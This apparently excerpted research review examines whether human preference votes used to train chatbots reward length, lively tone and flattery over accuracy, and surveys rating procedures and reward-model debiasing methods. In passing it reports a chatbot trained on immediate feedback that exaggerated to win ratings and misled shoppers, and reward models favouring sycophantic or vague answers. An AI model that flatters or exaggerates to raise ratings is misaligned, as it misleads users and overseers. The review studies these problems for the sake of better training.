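Neither benchmark can show whether a model's manner came from preference data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduces software that can help investigate this by measuring which personality traits a set of comparisons rewards and which traits a model displays. If Arena's votes favoured enthusiasm, for example, and a model became more enthusiastic after training on them, the votes would be a plausible cause. To confirm this, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model without those votes, or with the votes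 for enthusiasm reversed, and compare the two.

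## Do raters endorse what they reward, and is it a mistake to reward it?

Enjoying a joke in an answer is not a mistake, but raters make one if the joke leads them to overestimate the answer's accuracy. People who use the votes also make a mistake if they treat a vote for the funnier answer as a vote for the more accurate one.

### Two views of a charming answer

On one view, a joke or a kind word is part of what makes an answer good. Somebody who asks how to break bad news to a friend may need encouragement as much as advice. On that view, if a developer removes the effect of humour and warmth from the votes, the trained model will be worse by the raters' own standards. Some raters may also be following their instructions when they reward warmth. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater,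 emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

On the other view, people collect ratings as evidence of accuracy and usefulness, so anything else that affects the ratings misleads them. For example, a hospital that consults a ranking before buying a chatbot wants to know whether the chatbot's answers are right. If people voted for a chatbot because they enjoyed its jokes, their votes don't help the hospital find that out.

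Whether it is a mistake to reward emotional appeal depends partly on the request. A correction for harshness would penalise a chatbot for roasting a user who asked to be roasted. But if a user describes chest pain and asks what it could be, a witty answer that wrongly blames indigestion is dangerous. A user who votes for it is mistaken by their own standard, because they wanted to know what was wrong. Warmth still has some value here, since a frightened person may take in more of a kind answer than a brusque one, but it is not evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

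Researchers studying fiction often want to measure taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, designed to separate stylistic preference from correctness. Correcting such data for emotion or originality would remove much of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Whether it is a mistake to reward a lively tone depends on what the ratings are for, even when the request stays the same. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a lively explanation to an equally accurate plain one. Someone choosing a chatbot to chat with can use that result as it stands, while someone comparing how much the chatbots know should treat it as a tie. A developer training one model for everybody has a harder choice. Training on such votes can make the model almost always answer in a lively tone, although 40% of voters preferred the plain explanation and the other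 60% only said which of two answers they preferred, not that they wanted every answer to be lively.

### What PRISM's participants said and what they rewarded

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether people reward the qualities they say they want. It used the PRISM data because its participants filled in a survey about their priorities before they talked to any chatbots. The analysis covers 1,396 people and their ratings of 29,347 answers.

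Participants rated the importance of being "factual and informative" at an average of 88.7 out of 100. Only being helpful and relevant scored higher, at 89.6. Being creative and inspiring scored 69.8.

Chen and colleagues then measured 12 features of each answer and estimated how strongly each feature was associated with ratings on a scale of 1 to 100. They compared only answers to the same prompt, and controlled for each answer's position on the screen and the model that wrote it. The table shows the change in rating associated with an increase of one standard deviation in some of these features.

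| Feature of the answer | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| No cut-off endings, repetition or invented dialogue | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Praise and validation, such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | −0.07 |

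Length had the strongest association with ratings, while positive wording and praise had almost none. If PRISM's participants hardly rewarded cheerfulness or flattery, there is little to correct for, whether or not rewarding them is a mistake.

However, the analysis could have missed some of the effect of tone. If one model is friendly in every answer and people like it for that, the regression attributes the advantage to the model, not to its friendliness. The measures are also crude. Software scored sentiment by rules and found praise by searching for set phrases, so neither measure would detect a dry joke. PRISM's 50-word limit also left little room for charm.

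Participants who said they wanted facts could also reward longer answers without contradicting themselves. The survey never asked about length, and a high importance score for one quality doesn't mean that others are unimportant. The survey item also combined "factual" with "informative", and when answers are only about 50 words long, a longer one can usually tell the reader more.

In comments written after their conversations, at least 24% of participants also asked at some point for longer or more detailed answers, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. These are minimums because the rules used to identify such requests missed most of them. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. These people, at least, knew about and endorsed their preference about length.

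More worryingly, participants perceived longer answers as more factual. After each conversation they rated how factual and informative their chosen answer was, and they tended to rate it higher the longer it was compared with the alternatives. The association was modest, at 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length. The association with the density of numbers and names, which might seem a better sign of factual content, was only 0.01.

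Nobody checked the facts in these answers, so the study can't show whether the longer ones were more factual, as participants believed. If they were, length was a reasonable clue, and correcting for it would penalise better answers. If they weren't, participants misjudged which answers were more factual, but their preference for facts wasn't a mistake.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who cared especially about a quality gave extra credit to answers that had it. When the researchers measured the qualities by features of the text, such as numbers and names for factuality, stated priorities made no difference on average (a coefficient of 0.00). When they instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, the coefficient was 0.85, clearly above zero. For example, people who put factuality unusually high among their priorities tended to give higher ratings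 to models that other people found factual. The relationship disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

Stated priorities therefore tracked the qualities that people perceived. But people can share the same misperception. If most people mistake length for factual accuracy, a long-winded model will gain a reputation for accuracy, and people who value accuracy will reward it. Raters could endorse the qualities they meant to reward and still be misled, as the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers probably were.

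The study also found no detectable difference between people in how much they rewarded positive sentiment. The estimated variation between conversations was four times as large as the variation between people. These estimates are rough, but they fit the idea that a cheerful tone suits some requests and not others.

### Tastes that people can't describe

Fiction has no correct answer for a rater to miss, so it offers a cleaner comparison of what people say they like and what they choose. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people first answered questions about their reading, including how much they cared about an original style, a surprising plot and writing that arouses feelings. Each then read 100 pairs of passages, mostly by human authors and about 150 words long, and chose the one they preferred from each pair.

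The readers agreed with one another only slightly, averaging 0.14 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their individual tastes were more predictable. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the others correctly 75.8% of the time, compared with about 62% for the best method based on the survey answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both accuracy figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the test results to decide which stage of training to report.

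Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have left out what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few to learn the connection, or that people's stated tastes may contradict their choices. The length of the passages may matter too, since a reader who loves surprising plots has little chance to show it in 150 words.

These readers' choices followed patterns that a computer could learn, so they weren't choosing at random. Readers can have consistent tastes that they can't describe, and counting only stated tastes as real would make most of what these readers liked look like error.

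Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found something similar on a much larger scale. They collected 317 million real-world judgments, such as upvotes for jokes, magazine editors' picks and decisions to accept research papers. For each kind of judgment, they compared a model that learned directly from the texts with one limited to criteria that people could write down or a program could check. These criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review.

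The unexplained preferences tended to involve work that human annotators found novel, clear and surprising. Emphasising written criteria also made the models lose more of this taste. A developer who counts only preferences that raters can justify may therefore discard part of the raters' liking for surprise. Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but not to have proved that it is unspoken knowledge.

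Even a genuine preference may be the wrong one to train on. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that general readers and literary experts mostly fell into separate groups when sorted by the story features that predicted their preferences. Neither group is wrong about what it enjoys, but a developer who trains on one group's ratings imposes that group's taste on the other.

### Wanting one more potato chip

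People sometimes choose things they would rather not want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

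Their mathematical model treats a person as two selves, one impulsive and one thoughtful. It describes someone scrolling through posts or videos. Each item is worth v to the thoughtful self, but takes time that would otherwise be worth W. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on anyway, with probability p each time. If the person visits at all, the averages are

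items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items that the thoughtful self wanted and the second part covers the extra ones. With invented numbers and W set to 1, the results might be:

| Content | v | q | p | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
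| More tempting | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More tempting and more valuable | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

A company that counts only the items seen can't distinguish more interesting content from more tempting content, although the more interesting content is worth four times as much to the user. If the content became even more tempting, use would rise steadily until p passed about 0.83. The net benefit would then be negative, so the user's thoughtful self would stop visiting and use would collapse.

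The last row shows why an appeal to impulse isn't always bad. A joke may tempt a reader to keep reading and also make the explanation more enjoyable or easier to remember. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore reject both the idea that more use means happier users and the idea that everything tempting is harmful.

The model applies only loosely to ratings. A rater comparing two answers is probably thinking harder than someone scrolling to the next video, though a quick thumbs-up may be more impulsive. The model also assumes that the thoughtful self's preferences are the person's real ones. That seems right for someone who regrets an evening spent watching videos, but less obviously right for someone who laughed at a silly joke and doesn't regret it.

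Feedback from real chatbot users can be just as ambiguous. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The paper suggests that this may show a weakness in short-term ratings, but could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

### Would raters stand by their choices?

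One way to tell whether a preference is a mistake is to ask whether raters would still endorse it after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. This test uses the raters' own standards, so nobody else has to decide whether they should like humor in an answer.

Asking whether raters endorse their ratings on reflection works best when reflection means learning a fact. In the shopping experiment in *RLHS*, buyers learned whether a product met their needs and then decided whether to return it. The regret rate, based on those decisions, was 64% for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 23% for the one trained with simulated outcomes. The first chatbot had clearly misled many of its users. But when a reader has enjoyed a joke, there is usually no similar fact left to learn.

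Without new facts, people may endorse whatever they believe they chose. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps.

One participant chose an answer that attributed Lucifer's title "morning star" to the brightness of the planet Venus. The participant praised the "specific and accurate information" in the rejected answer when shown it, although that answer called Lucifer himself a planet.

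However, some participants' explanations still matched their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. The page also showed only one answer, and people may not remember or care much about a choice between two mediocre ones. Still, a developer who asked these participants whether they stood by their choices would often have heard them defend an answer they had rejected.

Asking raters again later has its own problems, because the same person can score the same answer very differently. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant's scores for an identical answer to an identical prompt were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive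 on the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the first person probably had no real preference about the greeting, while the second made one up from whatever came to mind. PRISM's participants often rated several answers side by side, so a greeting may also have scored higher when the other answers were worse. A second rating isn't automatically more considered than the first. A joke that seemed funny earlier in the week may seem tiresome later just because the person's mood has changed.

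Reflection may not undo the effect of flattery either. If a reply has persuaded people that they were in the right, they might endorse its advice even more firmly after thinking about it for a week.

Telling raters which answer is correct, as in the proposed experiment on humour, avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't otherwise influence their judgment. Raters who then switch to the accurate answer were mistaken by their own standard. Those who still choose the lively answer sincerely prefer it, and whoever uses the ratings has to decide whether that preference is what they wanted to measure.

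## Can better instructions and rating procedures reduce the effect?

In tests against known answers, raters judged facts more accurately when they saw well-chosen evidence, and judged advice more accurately once they knew how it turned out. Developers have described most other remedies, such as stricter guidelines or asking raters for written reasons, without reporting whether they work. No study seems to have tested whether any of these procedures weakens the effect of a joke, an alarming tone or a surprise.

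A fair test would randomly assign raters to the old or the new procedure, show both groups the same answers, and compare their choices with independently verified facts. Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for those facts, because raters can agree on the wrong answer.

### Guidelines that put truth first

Written guidelines can tell raters what to do when one answer is more accurate and the other more appealing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that OpenAI had raters put helpfulness to the user first when they compared answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The models therefore learned from ratings that gave truth less weight than the final evaluation did.

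The guidelines printed in *HelpSteer2-Preference* rank four qualities: following the user's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. When these conflict, raters should favour the one higher on the list. Two other rules work against flattery and false confidence. Raters should prefer an answer that challenges a false assumption in the question, such as the belief that leaves contain red pigment all summer, and one that admits uncertainty when the question has no definite answer.

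Other researchers deliberately let raters decide which qualities matter most. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gave its 16 annotators four qualities to consider but no fixed weights, to learn how people trade them off. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's annotators to follow their own opinions rather than an external standard. This approach makes sense for studying what people like, but raters can follow the instructions and still vote for a charming, inaccurate answer.

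Ordinary people can apply guidelines that separate warmth from usefulness. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) studies advice that offers empathy at the expense of the user's goal. Two lay raters read descriptions of each score and worked examples, took a comprehension check, and then scored 191 responses. Their average scores agreed closely with the researchers' scores, at 0.82 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The study had no group without instructions, so we don't know how much the guidelines contributed to this agreement.

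The closest thing to a controlled test of instructions used AI judges. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared two GPT-4o judges that differed only in their prompts and in how software extracted their verdicts. One judge's prompt was much longer and included an instruction to write its own answer before comparing the other two. That judge agreed with the verified labels considerably more often on long factual answers. Human raters might also benefit from noting what a correct answer should contain before they read an emotionally appealing one, but the experiment did not test this.

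### Biases that instructions add

Instructions can also create preferences. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* tell raters to prefer better formatting when the user hasn't asked for a particular format, and to choose the shorter answer if two otherwise tie. They also tell raters to call an answer "much better" if only that answer is correct, or if the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. One worked example praises the winning answer's "style and formatting". A reward model trained on these ratings may learn to score tidy layouts higher partly because the raters followed their instructions.

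*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how people respond to structure, jargon, length and sycophancy. It instructed participants to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses". This may have led people who normally ignore layout to judge it, which could make their preference for structured answers look stronger than it usually is.

A rule against emotional language could make raters mark down good answers, such as a kind and accurate reply to a frightened patient. A safer rule would let tone decide only between equally accurate answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* has a similar rule for its mildest grade, "slightly better", which raters should use only when the answers don't differ in correctness or in following instructions.

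### Separate scores and written reasons

If raters score correctness separately, they can record that an answer is delightful but wrong. But Hosking and colleagues found that an assertive tone distorts correctness scores too.

Detailed scoring can also work worse than a simple choice. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. On some tasks, 51 lawyers scored the documents against checklists written by legal experts, and on others they chose the better document from each pair. The choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and the checklist scores matched it 54.2% of the time, while guessing would match it 50% of the time. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes and a checklist took 4.7.

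But the better documents were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers replaced the weaker document with a new version that reversed the difference in length. They estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the better document's advantage over chance. If that applied to all the choices, the lawyers would have picked the better document only about 56% of the time without the effect of length, hardly more often than with the checklist. Longer legal documents may be more thorough, so the lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to favour them. The researchers defined the better document by the quality its prompt asked for, not by verified accuracy.

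Requiring raters to give a reason should slow them down and make them look for a difference they can name, but it also takes a lot of work. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five raters judged each pair of answers. The guidelines asked each rater for 50 to 250 words on each answer's helpfulness score and 10 to 50 on the choice between them, which adds up to between 330 and 2,750 words per pair across all raters. The paper doesn't compare these ratings with ratings made without reasons.

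The reason a rater writes down may not be the real one. In Wu's experiment, people readily defended answers they had rejected. Written reasons may not help a reward model either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained one model to write out the raters' reasons before naming the better answer, and another to name the better answer immediately. The model that wrote out reasons scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and the other scored 90.0. This comparison tested reasons as training material, but did not test whether writing them made the raters more careful.

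A marked error or a cited source is more useful than a general explanation because someone else can check it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) divided answers into single claims and gave annotators up to ten pieces of possible evidence for each. Annotators had to record the link they used to judge the claim and quote the relevant passage. A rater can't do this after reading only an answer's cheerful opening. But the procedure is slow and covers only claims that a source can support or contradict.

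### Evidence, AI assistants and experts

The best controlled comparison of rating procedures is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The Google DeepMind team asked online workers to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Workers with web access but no AI assistance were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker.

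In the main experiment, ten separate groups of workers checked sentences with different kinds of help. The researchers focused on 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about, of which it judged only 60.5% correctly. Workers without help got 69.3% right, and those who saw both the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence got 73.3% right. The search results alone made no detectable difference, so the improvement seems to have come from the selected passages.

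Showing workers the AI's verdict was riskier than showing them only the passages. When the verdict was right, workers who saw it with the evidence and reasoning reached 86% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers without help. The passages alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

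In a later round, workers from the same pool got 82.7% of all the sentences right without help, probably because they had practised. On the difficult sentences, the selected passages no longer improved their accuracy, and the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

Jain and colleagues had workers judge single sentences but did not vary the tone. The method might also reduce the effect of tone, because someone who checks one sentence against a relevant passage is less likely to be swayed by the rest of the answer. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with lively and plain versions of each answer.

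AI may now be better than people at checking facts. In the 2025 study of AI judges, those with tools for checking claims agreed with the verified labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. Jain and colleagues got their best result by combining AI and human judgments. They accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used the majority view of workers who had seen the evidence, which gave the right label for 91.3% of sentences. One drawback is the computing required, since the AI judged each sentence 50 times.

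HelpSteer3-Preference encourages raters to search the web but forbids them to use language models. This protects raters from an AI's misleading verdict but also deprives them of evidence that an AI could find.

It also uses specialist raters, requiring a relevant degree for scientific answers and software engineering experience for code. Experts should recognise some errors without looking anything up, so they should need to rely less on how an answer is written. This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not have non-specialists rate the same answers for comparison.

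Expert raters are expensive, and expertise doesn't remove every outside influence. Yang and colleagues valued the time of the lawyers in JudgmentBench at $48,500 for 3,069 judgments, or about $16 each. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience, but the length of the answers may still have swayed them. In fiction, experts also have different tastes from other readers, so hiring them may replace one preference with another instead of correcting an error.

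### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

Averaging several ratings cancels out individual moods, slips and quirks. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how many raters this takes. They selected 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two answers, and randomly assigned people to read the answers or hear them in a computer-generated voice. Ninety-four people passed an attention check and rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 100.

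The reliability of one person's ratings was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio, a difference that could be due to chance. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers themselves rather than from who rated them or from chance. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For text, this gives 0.56 with four raters and 0.74 with nine. By a common convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good, so text falls just short of good with nine raters, who cost nine times as much as one. The researchers suggest having an AI rate the answers first and using fewer people on prompts where its ratings clearly differ. They estimate that this would cut the cost of those prompts by about a third.

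High reliability doesn't mean that the ratings are right. In the autumn leaves example, the accurate, plain answer wins 62% of votes if both answers have the same tone, but only 43% if the wrong answer is livelier. If raters vote independently, a majority of them will choose the accurate answer this often:

| Number of raters | Both answers have the same tone | The wrong answer is livelier |
|---|---|---|
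| 1 | 62% | 43% |
| 9 | 77% | 33% |
| 99 | 99% | 8% |

Adding raters helps when their errors are random, because those errors tend to cancel out, but it makes the wrong result more certain when most raters share a bias.

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers made many of the same mistakes. Their majority was right 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. A majority of five people who are each right 75.1% of the time would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. Some sentences were probably hard for nearly everyone.

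Discarding unusual ratings has the same limitation. *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. This raised the measure of agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping pairs without a clear winner raised it to 0.878, but neither step made any rater more accurate. If four raters prefer the funny answer and a fifth notices that it is wrong, this procedure would probably discard the fifth rater's judgment.

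### Showing both answers in the same format

Developers could remove headings, bold text and emojis before raters see the answers, or have a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain tone. Raters would then have less to judge besides the content. However, a rewrite can change a fact, and some formatting helps readers. No controlled comparison seems to have tested whether neutral formatting helps raters choose the more accurate answer.

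The audio experiment comes closest to answering this question, because everybody in the main audio group heard the same neutral voice and nobody could skim an answer or see how long it was. Longer answers still got higher ratings, but the effect of length was about 40% larger for text. Audio comparisons took longer, averaging 136 seconds against 79 for text.

The format also changed which answers people preferred. Listeners and readers chose the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as chance would produce. Broukhim and colleagues did not check the answers' accuracy, so neither group's choices can serve as the standard for judging the other's. A voice also adds its own tone, and in a follow-up test, the most expressive voice widened the gap between listeners' ratings of the answers they preferred and those they rejected.

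### Rating again later

A second rating can show whether a preference was only a passing reaction. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to test their models. Leaving out the weak preferences would remove some of the influence of tone if tone mostly decides close comparisons, but someone who strongly prefers a funny answer may prefer it again three days later.

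People learn more from a delay if they use the advice in the meantime. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with chatbots, and asked again when they opened an email that seemed related. The participants re-rated 71 conversations after an average of 44 hours. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 cases and rose in 3, but the average change was not statistically significant.

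One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. The study had only eight participants and tested several ratings, so even the fall in trust could be due to chance. The method also requires software that reads people's conversations and email, although participants could choose whether to share their browsing history.

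The shopping experiment in *RLHS* provides stronger evidence because each buyer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, that a product either met or didn't. Once buyers learned the outcome, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5. The average rating of the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71.

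The immediate ratings didn't reflect how much worse the first chatbot had served its users. The researchers scored each decision at −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. Users of the first chatbot averaged −0.16 and users of the second 0.43. An immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen, so a chatbot can raise it by exaggerating, but exaggeration no longer helps once the user has the product.

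Because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, *RLHS* had language models play the user and predict the outcome during training. A model trained this way also did better on separate tests of hallucination, averaging 0.50 compared with 0.43 for a model trained on immediate feedback. But many answers have no outcome to wait for, so a user may never learn, for example, that an amusing explanation of red leaves was wrong.

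### Voters without instructions

Most of these remedies suit paid raters, whom a developer can train, test and ask for evidence. Public voting sites deliberately require much less. Visitors to compar:IA, the French government's site, don't need an account. They tick a box to allow reuse of their data, enter any prompt they like and vote. Termignon and colleagues report that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and that its designers wanted as few obstacles to participation as possible. Users who click the thumbs-up button in a chatbot don't have to compare two answers.

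A site like compar:IA or Arena could ask voters which answer is more accurate as well as which they prefer, or show them evidence for the main claims before they vote. Each extra step would probably drive some visitors away, and those who stayed might be more patient and more interested in accuracy than the typical user.

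## Can reward models and rankings be corrected afterwards?

Researchers can reduce a reward model's bias towards length, jargon and vagueness without replacing the human ratings it learned from. Some of these corrections overcorrect, so the model gives lower scores for features that good answers also have. None of the papers discussed here tested a correction for humour or novelty.

A good repair should reduce the bias it targets, keep the reward model accurate on independent tests, and not introduce another bias.

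### Adding counterfactual pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to have more of the feature, then rewrite that version to have less. GPT-4o rewrote both versions, so its general style could not explain a difference between them. Four public reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

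The table shows how often the reward models and the people favoured the version with more of the feature. The last two columns show the change after the repair, in percentage points.

| Feature | Reward models favoured it | People favoured it | Change in reward models' rate | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
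| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Before the repair, the reward models ranked 39.4% of pairs differently from the human majority. Three general-purpose models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time.

To see whether the reward models had learned these preferences from their training labels, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four. When only one answer was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models tended to choose the answer with more of a feature (average correlation +0.36), while people leaned slightly against it (−0.12). For length, vagueness and sycophancy,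 the correlations in the training labels were close to those in people's judgments of the rewritten pairs. The labels therefore explain the models' preference for lists better than their preference for length or vagueness. Skywork also mixes labels from people and AI, so its labels don't reflect only human preferences.

To correct the reward models, the researchers found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected answer and left the chosen answer unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 pairs for each feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

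Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance would produce, and the human judges for vagueness were three of the researchers. The reward models had favoured structure and sycophancy no more often than people did, so making them favour these features less moved them away from human judgment.

Human judgment is also a limited standard here, because this test counts a reward model as correct when it scores highest the same funny wrong answer that raters choose. The test can detect when a reward model exaggerates people's tastes, but not when it reproduces their mistakes.

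### Separating length from quality

ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, separates length from quality during training. The reward model produces two scores for each answer, q for quality and n for the nuisance feature, and their sum has to predict the raters' choices. Leaving aside a term that keeps the two outputs distinct, training reduces

−log P(chosen beats rejected) + λ × (|corr(q, length)| − corr(n, length))

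where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to q + n, corr is a correlation, and λ sets the weight of the second part. That part pushes the correlation between q and length towards zero and makes n follow length as closely as possible. Developers then discard n and train the language model on q alone.

The method can also remove credit for real quality. If longer answers in the data are also more complete, q can be uncorrelated with length only if it underweights completeness. A version for humour would also need a humour score for every training answer, with all the labelling problems seen in Arena's study of tone.

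InfoRM, also from 2024, limits how much information about an answer the reward model can use, so that training keeps what helps predict preferences and drops the rest. It doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted feature. The limit may remove accidental patterns, but if raters do reward jokes, humour helps predict their choices, so InfoRM is likely to keep it.

Developers can also correct for length after training. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every character. A more careful method, locally weighted regression, estimates how reward usually changes with length across many answers and subtracts that amount. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares both with its own method, which changes the reward model's internal workings.

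### Changing neurons in a trained reward model

The three researchers, from the Japanese company NTT, targeted five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the wording of the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They ran 500 pairs of answers through a reward model and recorded each neuron's activation, a number the network computes on the way to a score. They picked out the neurons whose activations rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When the reward model scored new answers, they replaced those neurons' activations with their median values to estimate what each answer would have scored if all answers had been alike in these five features.

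They tested the methods on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" pairs and the plainer style in "hard" ones. These are the results for FsfairX, a public reward model built on Llama 3:

| Correction | Easy pairs correct | Hard pairs correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
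| Neuron intervention | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Locally weighted regression nearly reversed the bias. FsfairX had done poorly when the better answer was plain, but after the correction it did poorly when the better answer was elaborate, and its overall accuracy did not change. The neuron intervention avoided this only because it barely changed FsfairX, altering fewer than 0.1% of its neurons. On RewardBench, the two length corrections raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to about 90%, while the intervention raised it to 86.8%.

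The intervention worked better on a smaller reward model called GRM, where it altered 1.7% of the neurons. GRM picked the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. Among the pairs with different numbers of exclamation marks, the best answer had more in 67.6% of pairs before the intervention and 61.9% after it. The corresponding figure for bold text stayed at about 65%.

Correcting a reward model for length can lead a language model trained on its choices to use more exclamation marks. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer after training with the uncorrected GRM. The fixed length penalty made its answers shorter but raised the average to 0.66. The average was 0.62 with locally weighted regression and 0.49 with the neuron intervention. The length corrections didn't have this side effect when FsfairX replaced GRM.

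The intervention had a small effect on truthfulness. It raised TruthfulQA scores by 0.3 to 1 point in three of four combinations of language model and reward model, and lowered them by 0.3 points in the fourth.

Shinoda and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of why leaves change colour. One answer is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone" that turns leaves red. The other is short and has no such invention. FsfairX scored the long answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. The intervention, which removes the influence of style but doesn't check facts, reversed the order, to −3.13 against −3.06. The researchers call the short answer correct, although it lists the red pigments among those that become visible as the green fades, and many trees make them in autumn.

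### Searching for biases automatically

Apart from InfoRM, these methods need somebody to name the bias first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to train a language model to suggest candidate biases. This explainer receives two answers, with the one the reward model scored higher marked, and proposes reasons for the difference, such as "uses concise, direct wording instead of conversational filler".

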